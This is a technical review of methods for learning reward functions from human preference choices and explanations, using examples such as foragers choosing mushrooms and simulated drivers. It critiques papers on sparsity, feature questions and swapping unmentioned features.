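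They then trained reward models on two sets of real preferences between pairs of texts. One, rm-static, has 76,300 pairs of machine-written replies. The other, SHP, has human-written ones. They replaced the last layer of a language model with a single reward score, put the penalty on the weights of that layer, and trained the whole network. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the model scored the preferred text higher:

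| Language model | rm-static, plain | rm-static, l1 | SHP, plain | SHP, l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 67.3 |

The gains of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points are probably slightly overstated, because each l1 figure is the best result from 13 penalty strengths, while the plain model had only one setting. Training the whole network also changes the features, whereas the theorem assumes they are fixed.

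In a second experiment, which is closer to the theory, Yao and colleagues froze Llama-3.2-1B and trained only the last layer, which has 2,048 inputs. They set the l1 penalty at 0.5/√n and didn't tune it. The model with the l1 penalty beat the one without it at every sample size on both data sets, and they report an accuracy improvement of 3 per cent or more. This is good evidence that sparsity helps prediction when data are scarce.

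It is much weaker evidence about relevance. On rm-static, the method kept about 4.5 per cent of the features (about 92) with 800 choices and about 7.5 per cent (154) with 3,200. On SHP the share rose from 4.2 to 7.2 per cent. Collecting more answers doesn't change how many features people care about, so at least one of the two selections on each data set must be wrong. More data and a weaker penalty let in more features, and nothing in the experiment shows which of them matter to people.

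### Many respondents with few choices each

Market researchers had reached the Bayesian version of this idea two decades earlier in their work on conjoint analysis, which includes discrete choice experiments on products. In *Models for Heterogeneous Variable Selection*, Gilbride, Allenby and Brazell (2006) objected to the usual practice of assuming that customers' weights follow a bell curve. Some customers value only a few attributes, and a bell curve can't represent a group whose weight on an attribute is exactly zero.

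According to Castelein, Fok and Paap (2020), in *Heterogeneous variable selection in nonlinear panel data models*, the 2006 model makes each customer's weight on an attribute either zero or a draw from a bell curve shared by all customers. This lets a program use data from other customers. If nearly all of them care about price, it can start a new customer with a high inclusion probability for price. However, every step goes through every possible combination of relevant attributes, which is infeasible for fifty attributes. Castelein and colleagues update one attribute's relevance indicator at a time, which needs two evaluations per attribute, and say that their program works with up to 50 or 100 attributes. They also replace the single bell curve with a mixture of several.

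They tested the method on 1,000 simulated people who each made 20 choices among three options with three attributes. In one version, 10 per cent of the true weights were zero, and the model estimated 7 per cent. It was less accurate at identifying which people had the zero weights. When a person's true weight was zero, only 24 per cent of the posterior draws for that weight were zero (36 per cent with a single bell curve). When the true weight wasn't zero, 6 per cent of the draws were still zero (8 per cent with the single curve). A household robot has to learn about one person, and twenty choices moved the probabilities in the right direction but usually didn't settle which attributes mattered to an individual.

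Most of the simulated weights were non-zero, so this was not a sparse problem. Real choices between meals came closer. Castelein and colleagues analysed a Dutch survey in which each person made 18 pairwise choices, and estimated the share of people who gave each attribute zero weight:

| Attribute | Four attributes shown (1,206 people) | Six attributes shown, no health advice (1,185 people) |
|---|---|---|
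| Price | 13% | 37% |
| Cooking time | 33% | 61% |
| Taste | 16% | 25% |

In the first group, only 4 per cent gave zero weight to whether the meal was healthy. The second group saw calories, fat and salt instead of a single health rating. As with the economists' indicators, a zero weight may reflect inattention rather than indifference.

Allowing exact zeros hardly changed the predictions. On choices the model hadn't seen, the total log-probability improved by about 1 for the four-attribute group and by 6.4 for the six-attribute group. The second improvement is fairly strong statistically, but spread over about 2,370 choices it is less than 0.003 per choice. Good predictions are weak evidence about whether a feature is relevant, because a model without exact zeros can use very small weights instead and predict almost as well.

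### Finding readable features in preference data

All of these methods start from a list of features. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) built the list from the data. They used seven data sets of preferences between language-model replies or online comments. For each pair, they represented both texts as lists of numbers that capture meaning and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses each difference using a few features from a larger set. They used 32 features per data set, with about four active in any one pair.

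GPT-5 described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature was strong. A smaller model then applied that description to other pairs, and Movva and colleagues dropped the feature if the results didn't match its actual values. They used the choices only after this step, in a logistic regression that estimated how each feature affected the chance of winning.

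The sparsity here differs from that in Yao and colleagues' theorem. A pair of texts differs in only a few features, but nothing pushes the reward weights towards zero. The autoencoder is also trained without data on which text people preferred. It learns features from what varies between the texts, so it can't learn a feature for tone if every reply in the data set has the same tone.

A model using all 32 features reached an average score of 0.672, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained directly on the text reached 0.766, so the readable features captured about two thirds of its improvement over guessing. Some of the features were useful to know about. For example, in data from LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because the other reply had complied with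 a toxic request.

The method can also estimate separate weights for each person. In the Community Alignment data, annotators on average strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but the model estimated that 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. Learning a personal weight for this single feature from 16 conversations improved the prediction score by up to 1.1 per cent.

Movva and colleagues warn that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. Each regression contains one feature and a control for length, so its coefficient is not a reward weight in the sense used so far. In the Community Alignment data, replies that mentioned environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that the annotators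 disliked these replies because sustainability was irrelevant to the question. A reward model that learned "sustainability is bad" would mark down a good answer to somebody who had asked about it.

Related methods look for features inside the language model itself. *SparseRM* (2025) selects the features that best separate preferred from rejected replies. On a test of truthfulness, four of its top ten features related directly to judging whether a statement is correct, including one for "WRONG, untrue remarks". *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) calls a feature positive if it tends to be active in replies that people prefer. One example is a feature for calculation and programming. People may well value such content, but a correlation can't establish that they preferred the replies because of it.

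Movva and colleagues checked the features against the reasons that annotators had written down for some of the Community Alignment choices. A language model compared 5,000 explanations with the features active in each pair. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60.4 per cent of cases, against 33.3 per cent for four features picked at random from the inactive ones. Movva and colleagues attribute some of the mismatches to short or careless explanations, and to people's difficulty in describing their own reasoning.

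## The case for asking which feature decided the choice

Movva and colleagues could check their features only against the explanations that some annotators had written. Basu and colleagues ask users which feature they consider most responsible for each choice. With seven features, the answer can carry up to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, compared with one bit for the choice itself.

Asking which feature decided the choice helps most when the choices alone cannot reveal it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough to hold toys. In training, every pair shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the user always prefers the large red box. No number of these choices can show whether she wants a large box or a red one, but she can answer "size" when asked.

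### Turning the answer into evidence

The learner needs to know how probable each answer is under each set of reward weights. Basu and colleagues use this formula:

P(user names f) = exp(ρ × w_f × |d_f|) / sum over all features i of exp(ρ × w_i × |d_i|)

Here d_f is the difference between the two examples on feature f, and ρ is a rationality coefficient for this type of answer. At ρ = 0 the user names features at random, and when ρ is large, she almost always names the feature with the largest product.

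Take two hypotheses about the user with the boxes, "only size matters" and "only colour matters". Each gives its own feature a weight of 1, and each starts with a probability of 0.5. The boxes differ by one unit on both features, so both hypotheses predict her choice with a probability of 0.73, and the choice leaves them at 0.5 each. Then she answers "size". With ρ = 2.5, a user who cares only about size gives that answer with probability e^2.5 / (e^2.5 + 1) ≈ 0.92, and a user who cares only about colour gives it with probability 0.08. The first hypothesis rises to

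0.5 × 0.92 / (0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.08) = 0.92

If she gives the same answer about a second pair, it reaches 0.993.

### Features that people dislike

The formula multiplies a signed weight by an absolute difference. That works for features people like, but it goes wrong for features they dislike.

Suppose a second forager hates green as much as the first loves it, so her weights are −2 for colour and 1 for smell. She sees the same two mushrooms, takes the yellow B and says that colour decided it. Under the formula, the probability that she would name colour is only 0.0004, compared with 0.06 for each feature she doesn't care about.

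A learner that uses this formula will draw absurd conclusions. Suppose it starts by giving the two foragers equal probability. The forager's choice of B raises the probability that she is the green-hater to 0.78, but her answer "colour" then cuts it to 0.002. The learner therefore gives a probability of 0.998 that she loves green, even though she rejected a green mushroom because of its colour.

This is probably a slip in the notation, because when Basu and colleagues later estimate ρ from real answers, they take the absolute value of the whole product, including the weight. They don't say which version the simulations used. If it was the printed one, negative weights would have caused problems, and at least one of their driving features, closeness to the edge of the road, would probably have a negative weight because most drivers want to avoid it.

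Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues use another formula to generate artificial reasons. It replaces the absolute difference with the chosen example's value minus the rejected one's, so a feature becomes a likely reason only if it favoured the choice. The table gives the probabilities for all six mushroom features, with ρ = 2.5 throughout:

| Quantity in the exponent | Green-lover (chose A) names colour | …names smell | Green-hater (chose B) names colour | …names smell |
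|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed weight × absolute difference | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.0004 | 0.75 |
| Absolute value of the product | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Weight × (chosen − rejected) | 0.97 | 0.0005 | 0.90 | 0.07 |

The second and third formulas disagree about the green-lover's smell answer. Smell counted against mushroom A, which she chose anyway, so it would be a strange reason to give. The absolute-value formula still allows it because Basu and colleagues treat the two answers as independent once the weights are given:

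P(choice, feature | w) = P(choice | w) × P(feature | w)

They call this a design choice. Its advantage is that a user who picks the wrong example by mistake can still name the right feature. They also mention an alternative, close to the third formula, that counts a feature as a plausible reason only if it agrees with the choice.

With the absolute value in place, only the choice can show whether the user likes or dislikes a feature. In the earlier example with 25 reward functions over colour and smell, after the green-lover chose mushroom A, the weight on colour was positive with probability 0.59, negative with probability 0.21 and zero with probability 0.20. When she adds that colour decided her choice, the probability of a zero weight falls to 0.05, and nearly all of the difference goes to a positive weight, which rises to 0.74. The probability of a negative weight stays at 0.21. The probability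 of her true reward function rises from 0.058 to 0.108.

The same answer also raises the probability that smell is irrelevant from 0.20 to 0.35, which is a mistake in her case. This happens because the formula treats naming colour as evidence that smell mattered less.

### Choosing pairs by volume removed

Basu and colleagues choose which pair to show with a method from Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. In a Bayesian update, the total probability falls below 1 before rescaling, and the lost amount is the volume removed. It equals 1 − P(a), where P(a) is the average probability of answer a under the learner's current beliefs. The program can't know the answer in advance, so it picks the pair with the largest expected value:

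expected volume removed = 1 − (sum over answers a of P(a)²)

With a feature question, an answer is a combination of a choice and a named feature, so seven features give 14 possible answers.

The expected volume is largest when the program can't predict the answer, either because the answer depends on weights it doesn't know or because the user is guessing. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a pair of identical examples maximises the expected volume. They recommend information gain instead, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known.

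Their proof concerns choices alone, but adding a feature question doesn't solve the problem. If two boxes are identical, the formula makes every feature equally likely to be named. Here are both criteria for the size and colour hypotheses:

| Pair | Volume, choice only | Bits gained | Volume, choice and feature | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red, small blue | 0.39 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
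| Large blue, small red | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Two identical boxes | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The identical boxes rank first by volume removed (tied for first when the learner asks only for choices), but they teach the learner nothing. Bıyık and colleagues say volume removal works in practice because the search usually gets stuck on another pair before it finds this useless optimum. Basu and colleagues also choose from a prepared pool of pairs, which should keep out many of the worst questions. In simulations with 100 random reward functions and four tasks, information gain led to faster learning than volume removal on every task. Those simulations had no feature questions, so the size of the benefit when users are asked about features is unknown.

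The table also shows that asking which feature decided the choice yields 0.61 bits on the pair where size and colour go together, nearly four times as much as a single choice on the pair that separates them.

### "I don't know"

Basu and colleagues let users skip the feature question when no feature stood out, and tried to predict when users would skip it. In their model, a user skips if every feature's probability of being named is within 0.066 of an even split, which for seven features means between about 0.08 and 0.21. The program could then avoid pairs for which the user would probably skip the question.

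They tested both ideas on one true reward function, with 100 simulated runs of 40 questions each:

| Condition | Probability of the true reward function | Probability of it and others close to it |
|---|---|---|
| User must name a feature | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| User may skip | 0.016 | 0.8 |
| User may skip, and the program plans for it | 0.003 | 0.23 |

The paper gives both 0.8 and 0.9 for the second condition. Letting users skip helped, but planning for skips made the results about as bad as asking no feature questions. This surprised Basu and colleagues, who suspect that the volume criterion interacts badly with the model of skipping. The test used only one reward function, so it is weak evidence, and nobody has repeated it with information gain.

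### Simulated drivers

Their main simulations are about driving style and use seven features: closeness to the centre of the lane, closeness to the edge of the road, alignment with the road, distance from other cars, speed, keeping to the right lane and not reversing. They built a pool of 7,000 pairs of manoeuvres from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 traffic situations. Every manoeuvre was the best available under some reward function. They simulated users with 20 different true reward functions and compared learning from choices alone with learning from choices plus features, for up to 40 questions.

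The first users were perfect. They always picked the better manoeuvre and named the most influential feature. Basu and colleagues compared the methods on four measures with an F test, which sets the difference between methods against the variation it leaves unexplained. Dividing F by the sum of F and 778 (its second number of degrees of freedom) gives a rough idea of the size of the effect:

| Measure | F(1, 778) | p | Approximate share of variation explained |
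|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true reward function | 374.02 | < .0001 | 32% |
| Total probability of reward functions close to it | 33.60 | < .0001 | 4% |
| Agreement between the best guess and the true weights | 4.89 | .02 | 0.6% |
| Regret when driving by the best guess | 10.14 | < .01 | 1.3% |

Feature answers did better on all four. The effect is large on the probability the learner gives to exactly the right function, but small on its best guess and on the resulting driving. These figures cover every stage from 0 to 40 questions, including the start, when the two methods can't differ.

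The second set of users made mistakes, but the feature question again did better on all four measures. Basu and colleagues ran each condition 100 times and reported F(1, 100,000) above 335 and p < .0001. With this many runs, almost any difference would be statistically significant. An F of 335 corresponds to about 0.3 per cent of the variation, so the effect is reliable but could be small.

Basu and colleagues gave the simulated noisy users a different error rate for each method, because people in a pilot had chosen more accurately when they also answered feature questions. Some of the advantage with noisy users may therefore come from better choices rather than from the feature answers. The comparison with perfect users avoids this problem, as do the tests that kept the choices perfect and varied only the accuracy of the feature answers. In those tests, performance ranged from about the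 level of choices alone, when users named features at random, to the level of perfect users.

Surprisingly, random answers did no harm, even though the learner still treated them as informative. The feature question seems worth asking if people can answer it reasonably well. In a small driving study, real users chose the manoeuvres learned with the feature question 74 per cent of the time.

### When the user has her own features

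Basu and colleagues accept that their question may not suit the unnamed features of a neural network. Conversely, people think in terms that the learner's list of features doesn't contain. The mushroom collector, for example, wants something "exotic", which might mean rough and tall to her and something else to another collector.

Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010), in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, had already tackled this for product recommendations. Their example is a "safe" car. A parent may mean airbags and child restraints, while someone who drives fast may mean good brakes and roll bars. Their program learns the user's definition and her weights together. A car's value to her is

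u(x) = r(x) + b × c(x)

where r(x) is the weighted sum over the listed features, c(x) is 1 if the car meets her definition and 0 if not, and b is what safety is worth to her. They had earlier published a simpler version, *Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization* (2009), in which the program already knew everything except the definition.

The program can ask a user which of two cars she prefers, or whether she considers a given car safe. The second question asks for a judgement about a feature, as Basu and colleagues' question does, but it concerns what the feature means rather than whether it mattered to a choice. Without the second question, her choices are hard to interpret. If she prefers car x to car y, x may be better on the listed features, or it may be the only one she considers safe. The program allows for both explanations until it has more evidence about her definition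 of "safe".

The program chooses its question by finding the feature weights, definition of safety and rival car that would make its current recommendation worst while remaining consistent with the user's answers. The loss in that case is the maximum regret, and the program splits it into a part from the listed features and a part from the safety bonus. Suppose the rival is better by 1 on the listed features and also gets a safety bonus of 2 that the recommended car lacks. The definition of safety then contributes more to the possible loss, so the program asks whether one of the cars is safe.

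Boutilier and colleagues tested this on simulated buyers choosing among about 2,100 products described by 20 yes-or-no features. The definitions combined 3.33 features on average. Switching between the two types of question halved the maximum regret in about 12 questions and found the best product after about 35. A strategy that favoured learning the definition first did almost as well. When definitions were twice as long, it took 100 questions to reduce the maximum regret to about a sixth of its starting value.

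The simulated buyers never made mistakes, and the program rules out every possibility that conflicts with an answer. If a real buyer made one mistake, the program could permanently rule out her true preferences. The Bayesian formulas of Basu and colleagues avoid this because an answer that fits a hypothesis poorly only lowers that hypothesis's probability, but their method cannot learn what "exotic" means.

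### Reasons in recent reward models

Recent work has moved from short lists of features to neural networks, where no single weight corresponds to "size" or "smoothness". A user's answer about which feature decided the choice therefore has to influence learning in some other way.

Nayak and colleagues train a network with two outputs, one for the reward and one that predicts which reasons the user ticked. Both outputs share a hidden layer, so learning to predict the reasons can change what the reward is based on. But nothing forces the network to reward smoothness when the user ticks "smoothness". They collected 350 choices with reasons, trained off-road robots with the resulting rewards, and asked three judges to compare the routes without knowing which method had produced them. The two weights in the table are how much the learned reward counted alongside the robot's built-in one:

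| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Judges' preference, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Judges' preference, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with a penalty on large or jumpy rewards | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with the penalty | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

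Reasons help a lot compared with choices alone. But the penalty helps at least as much and requires no extra effort from the user. Adding reasons to the penalty makes no consistent difference, so this is weak evidence for collecting them.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues connect the reason to the reward more directly. A language model turns a sentence such as "the cube is larger" into a direction in the space where the network represents the robot's behaviour. Training then makes the part of the reward along that direction explain the choice, and pushes the remaining part to be equal for both examples. In one test, the larger of two cubes had the same colour throughout training, and the colours were then swapped. When the task was to pick up the larger cube, a model trained without reasons ranked 60 per cent of the new pairs correctly. Adding the reasons as an extra training target gave 62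 per cent, and the more direct method gave 82 per cent. That method still reached 78 per cent when only a quarter of the choices came with a reason. All the reasons were artificial and correct, so it is still unclear how well the method works with reasons written by people.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, turn the question around. Their robot first works out from earlier demonstrations which features the user taught badly. It then names one and asks her to focus on it when she compares two motions. The learner assumes that she follows the instruction:

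P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ρ₁w₁d₁ + ρ₂w₂d₂ + …)))

with ρ set to zero for every feature that the robot didn't mention. In a study with 12 people, who had been told which four goals to pursue, naming the feature led to significantly better rewards after ten questions. So did starting with beliefs that were deliberately vague about the badly taught feature, and the two together did better still. Both used the correct list of badly taught features, which a real robot would have to work out.

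In simulation, naming the feature helped less. When only one feature was badly taught, performance rose over the first few questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

The method also depends on people following the robot's instructions. If the robot asks the green-loving forager to consider only smell, she should pick mushroom B, although she prefers A overall. If she picks A anyway, the learner will take it as evidence that she likes A's bad smell. One participant in the study wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

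## The case for treating unmentioned features as irrelevant

When people explain a choice, they usually mention what mattered to them and leave out what didn't. A forager who says she took a mushroom "for the colour" therefore suggests that its other five features didn't matter to her. Linguists study this kind of inference in the field of pragmatics. Peng and colleagues base their learner on it. They assume that the user is a teacher who wants the learner to understand her, so they treat the features she doesn't mention as irrelevant.

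Their method collects two kinds of feature judgement. The user can compare the examples on every feature without saying which ones matter, and she can describe in words what mattered to her choice.

### Comparing mushrooms one feature at a time

The forager's reward function used fixed scores of −1, 0 and +1 for the values of each feature, so only the weights were unknown. Peng and colleagues have the learner estimate the scores too. If rⱼ is the score for feature j, the reward is

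R(x) = w₁r₁(x₁) + w₂r₂(x₂) + … + w₆r₆(x₆)

After choosing between two mushrooms, the user says which has the better colour, which has the better height, and so on. The learner treats each of these answers as a small Bradley-Terry choice, with the feature's score in place of the whole reward:

P(A's colour over B's colour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(green) − r(yellow))))

The feature loss is the sum of −log P over all the feature answers, and the learner minimises

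loss = (1 − β) × choice loss + β × feature loss

With β = 0 the learner ignores the feature answers, and with β = 1 it ignores the choices. Peng and colleagues tried various values and found that 0.5 consistently worked best. At 0.5, the feature answers initially contribute more to the loss than the choices do, because each choice comes with six feature answers. If the learner starts out giving every answer a probability of one half, the choice loss is 0.69 per pair and the feature loss is 4.16.

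The feature probabilities don't contain the weights, so an answer about height can change the score for "tall", but only choices can change how much height counts in the total reward. This is clearer in the workshop version by Peng and colleagues, which uses different symbols for a feature's score and the total reward.

Suppose the forager answers the questions about mushrooms A and B. She likes A's colour and B's smell. She doesn't care about texture or height, but when pressed she picks the smooth mushroom and the tall one. Say the learner fits a score gap of 1 in whichever direction she named, and every weight starts at 1. The two mushrooms then have the same estimated reward, so the learner gives her choice of A a probability of 0.5. One step of gradient descent (with β = 0.5 and a step size of 1) changes each weight by a quarter of its score gap:

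| Feature | Score gap, A minus B | Weight before | Weight after | True weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | +1 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Smell | −1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Texture | −1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Height | +1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 |

Height rises exactly as much as colour, and smell falls exactly as much as texture. The learner needs more choices, with other combinations of features, to find out that two of the four are irrelevant.

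The feature comparisons do supply directions. Once every score points the right way, no weight needs to be negative, so each weight has three possible values (0, 1 and 2) instead of five. This cuts the number of reward functions from 15,625 to 3⁶ = 729, but all 64 patterns of relevance are still possible.

### What happens to ties

The lack of an "indifferent" answer to feature comparisons matters a lot when the reward depends on only a few features. A user who cares only about colour cannot truthfully answer the questions about the other five features.

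The paper contains two conflicting rules for such ties. The loss formula counts an answer only if one side is strictly better, so it would exclude ties. But Peng and colleagues also write that their simulated queries "return 1 if A is preferred to B, and −1 otherwise", which would record every tie as a preference for B.

Because ties count as votes for B, and the taller mushroom is B in about half of the randomly ordered pairs, the labels favor tall over medium about as often as the reverse. The best fit therefore gives both heights the same score, and a feature whose values all have the same score contributes nothing, whatever its weight. With enough pairs, the comparisons would reveal which features are irrelevant. A real forager with a casual preference for tall mushrooms would pick the tall one every time, so her answers would not reveal that height is irrelevant.

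The rule would also affect the choices. If only colour matters and the mushrooms are random, a third of the pairs have the same colour, so the user has no preference between them. With three relevant features, about one pair in seven is a tie, averaging over the possible weights. Calling every tie "B" adds noise, and a learner that sees only choices may fit that noise by giving weight to irrelevant features.

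### Swapping what she didn't mention

The other part of the method starts from the user's description of what mattered. Peng and colleagues considered also asking which features are irrelevant, but decided that this would be redundant and that the list might be long. (It is redundant only if people reliably mention everything relevant.)

From the description, the learner marks each feature as mentioned or unmentioned. It then makes new training pairs:

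1. Copy both examples.
2. Choose some of the unmentioned features and exchange their values between the two copies.
3. Give the new pair the same label as the original.
4. Go back to the original examples and repeat for every other combination of unmentioned features.

Anyone implementing this should follow the pseudocode in the paper's appendix. The shorter version in the main text never restores the original values, so code that follows it literally would carry swaps over from one combination to the next.

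In the paper's example, each option has two features, and the user chooses between (0, 1) and (10, 2). She prefers (0, 1) and says the first feature mattered, perhaps because it measures poison. Swapping the second feature's values between the options gives (0, 2) and (10, 1), and the learner records that she prefers (0, 2).

Now take mushrooms A and B again, and let the forager say that colour and smell mattered. She has left out four features. Shape and heaviness are the same in both mushrooms, so exchanging them does nothing. Texture and height differ, which makes three new pairs:

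| Pair | Texture, A minus B | Colour | Height | Smell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Texture swapped | +2 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Height swapped | −2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Both swapped | +2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

All four pairs are labelled "A is better". Of the 7,050 reward functions that rank A above B, only 950 do so in every row of the table. The share of functions that give texture zero weight rises from 19 to 74 per cent. For height, which differs by less, it rises from 20 to 42 per cent.

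If m unmentioned features differ between the two examples, there are 2ᵐ − 1 new pairs, since each feature can be swapped or not and one of the combinations is the original pair. With six features in total, there are up to 31 new pairs when one feature matters, up to 7 when three do, and none when all six do. Two random mushrooms have the same value for a given feature a third of the time, so the averages are lower, about 12 when one feature matters and 3.6 when three do.

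None of these pairs adds information about the features the forager mentioned. The difference in colour is the same in all 32 versions of a choice, yet the loss counts them as 32 separate answers. If she picked the wrong mushroom by accident, the learner gets 31 more copies of her mistake. Choices between very different mushrooms also count for more than choices between similar ones. Dividing the loss for each choice by its number of versions would fix both problems, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.

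### Why the weight goes to zero

Peng and colleagues explain the idea behind swapping but don't prove that it works. The following argument, which is not theirs, applies to a linear reward whose feature scores are already fixed.

Write dⱼ for the chosen example's score on feature j minus the rejected one's. The loss for one pair is

log(1 + exp(−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₆d₆)))

Swapping the height values within a pair reverses the sign of the height difference d and changes nothing else. If the user never mentions height, every pair in the enlarged data set has a twin with the opposite height difference and the same label. Changing the weight on height from w to −w then gives each pair the loss its twin had before, so the total loss stays the same.

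The loss is also convex, so its value halfway between two sets of weights is never higher than the average of its values at those two sets. Height weights of w and −w give the same loss, and zero is halfway between them, so a height weight of zero can't give a higher loss than either. If a set of weights minimises the total loss, it therefore still does after its height weight is set to zero. If height differs in at least one pair, the loss is strictly convex in the height weight, and every minimiser has a height weight of exactly zero.

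For example, the forager picks a mushroom that is one step greener and one step taller than the other, and mentions only colour. With a colour weight of 2, the losses are:

| Weight of height | Original pair | Pair with height swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.313 | 0.049 | 0.181 |
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.313 | 0.181 |

On the original pair, a height weight of 1 looks better than zero, so a learner concludes that she likes tall mushrooms. Adding the swapped pair makes zero the best weight.

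If the user never makes a mistake, the loss has no minimiser, because the learner can find weights that get every choice right and then keep reducing the loss by scaling them up. Even then, setting the height weight to zero never increases the loss, whatever the other weights are.

When the weights are small, swapping acts like a penalty on the square of wⱼdⱼ for each unmentioned feature. Unlike the l1 penalty, it doesn't penalize the mentioned features, so the learner doesn't have to refit their weights afterwards. It is closer to the soft masks in *Masked IRL*, but uses the user's own description instead of GPT-4o's guess.

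The argument holds only if the user leaves out height every time the options differ in it. A feature she mentions only sometimes gets an intermediate weight. Suppose half of the forager's pairs differ only in smell, and she mentions smell each time. In the other half, the mushrooms differ in smell and also by one step in colour, and she mentions only colour. With plenty of data, the inferred weight on smell is about 0.46 instead of 1.

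### Irrelevant here or irrelevant everywhere

If the forager doesn't mention height, she may mean that she never cares about it, or only that it made no difference between these two mushrooms. Peng and colleagues describe how to implement each reading. If she never cares, the unmentioned features can take any possible value in the new pairs. If she meant only this pair, the learner should only exchange the values it has seen. Peng and colleagues chose the second reading because they considered it more cautious, and they didn't compare the two.

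For mushrooms A and B, with four features unmentioned, filling in every possible value of those features gives 3⁸ = 6,561 versions of the pair, compared with four from swapping. Of the 7,050 reward functions that rank A higher in the original pair, 950 still do after every swap, and only 34 do in all 6,561 versions. The learner would therefore learn far more from a single answer by treating unmentioned features as irrelevant, if that assumption were correct.

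Both mushrooms are round, so a forager who loves round ones may still not mention shape. Filling in every possible value would create pairs in which only B is round and still label A as better, which could be wrong. Swapping values between the two mushrooms leaves shape unchanged because both are round. Swapping also works with continuous features such as price, whose possible values can't all be listed.

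Some of this caution is lost in a linear model that gives height a single weight. Swapping tall and medium pushes that weight towards zero, which reduces the effect of height on every comparison, including one between a tall mushroom and a short one. If each height has its own score, the same swap only pushes the scores for tall and medium together, and short can still be better or worse than both.

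### Simulated foragers

Peng and colleagues tested the method on mushrooms with six random reward functions. Two of them had one relevant feature, two had three, and two had six. A simulated user judged random pairs of mushrooms and gave one of four kinds of answer:

| Answers collected | Choice | Feature comparisons | Description, followed by swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | Yes | No | No |
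| Choices and comparisons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Choices and descriptions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reward model had a small linear network for each feature and a final layer that combined their outputs. Peng and colleagues trained it five times from different random seeds and measured the probability it gave to the truly best mushrooms.

Collecting everything led to the fastest learning and collecting only choices to the slowest. Leaving out either comparisons or descriptions made the results slightly worse, and both were especially helpful when the learner had seen few pairs. The advantage was greatest when few features mattered, which Peng and colleagues believe is usual in real life. The paper shows these results as curves without giving the size of the gains. In a user study, 36 people worked from reward functions that the researchers gave them, and the results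 pointed the same way.

The simulated user read the relevant features off the true reward function, so she named them without error. A single description from such a user settles all six inclusion indicators, and a learner could then delete the unmentioned features. If only one feature matters and its values have a known order, one choice between mushrooms that differ on it would then identify the best mushrooms. Peng and colleagues didn't include a learner that deletes features, so their results can't show that making swapped pairs is any better. The user's descriptions were also correct for every pair, not just the one she was shown, so the experiment didn't test the benefit of the cautious reading.

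When all six features are relevant, descriptions shouldn't help, because there is nothing to swap. Yet Peng and colleagues report that choices with descriptions improved on choices alone for all three kinds of reward function. This may be random variation between runs, or some of the six "relevant" features may have got a weight of zero, which is among the values that the paper draws from.

The treatment of ties could also account for part of the advantage. Suppose only colour matters, both mushrooms are yellow, and the simulated user picks B by default. A learner that uses only choices will take this as evidence about texture, height or whatever else differs. If the learner swaps, the new pairs contradict each other on all of those features, which cancels the false evidence. If ties did count as votes for B, some of the gain with one relevant feature came from removing noise that a "no preference"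 answer would have prevented.

The success measure may also favour swapping. If the probability of the best mushrooms is calculated from the exponential of each reward, as in the Bradley-Terry model, it depends on the size of the weights as well as on the ranking. With one relevant feature scored −1, 0 or +1, a weight of 1 puts 67 per cent of the probability on the best mushrooms and a weight of 3 puts 95 per cent, although both rank all 729 mushrooms identically. Each pass through the enlarged data set contains up to 32 times as many pairs, so swapping may have raised the probability just by making the weights grow faster. A count of correctly ranked pairs would have avoided this problem because it depends only on the ranking.

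### Flight bookings described by real people

In the second experiment, Peng and colleagues used human-written descriptions from a flight-booking data set that Lin and colleagues collected in 2022. Each flight has eight features: the price, the number of stops, the length of the longest stop, how long before a meeting it arrives, and one feature each for American, Delta, JetBlue and Southwest. Each reward weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

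In the original task, people saw three flights and described the best one under a given reward function. Peng and colleagues turned each set of three into two pairwise choices. They gave GPT-4 the description and the list of features, and had it mark each feature as mentioned or not. They did little to improve the prompt. On 20 randomly chosen reward functions, with five training runs each, the full method needed fewer examples to reach an accurate reward than learning from choices alone.

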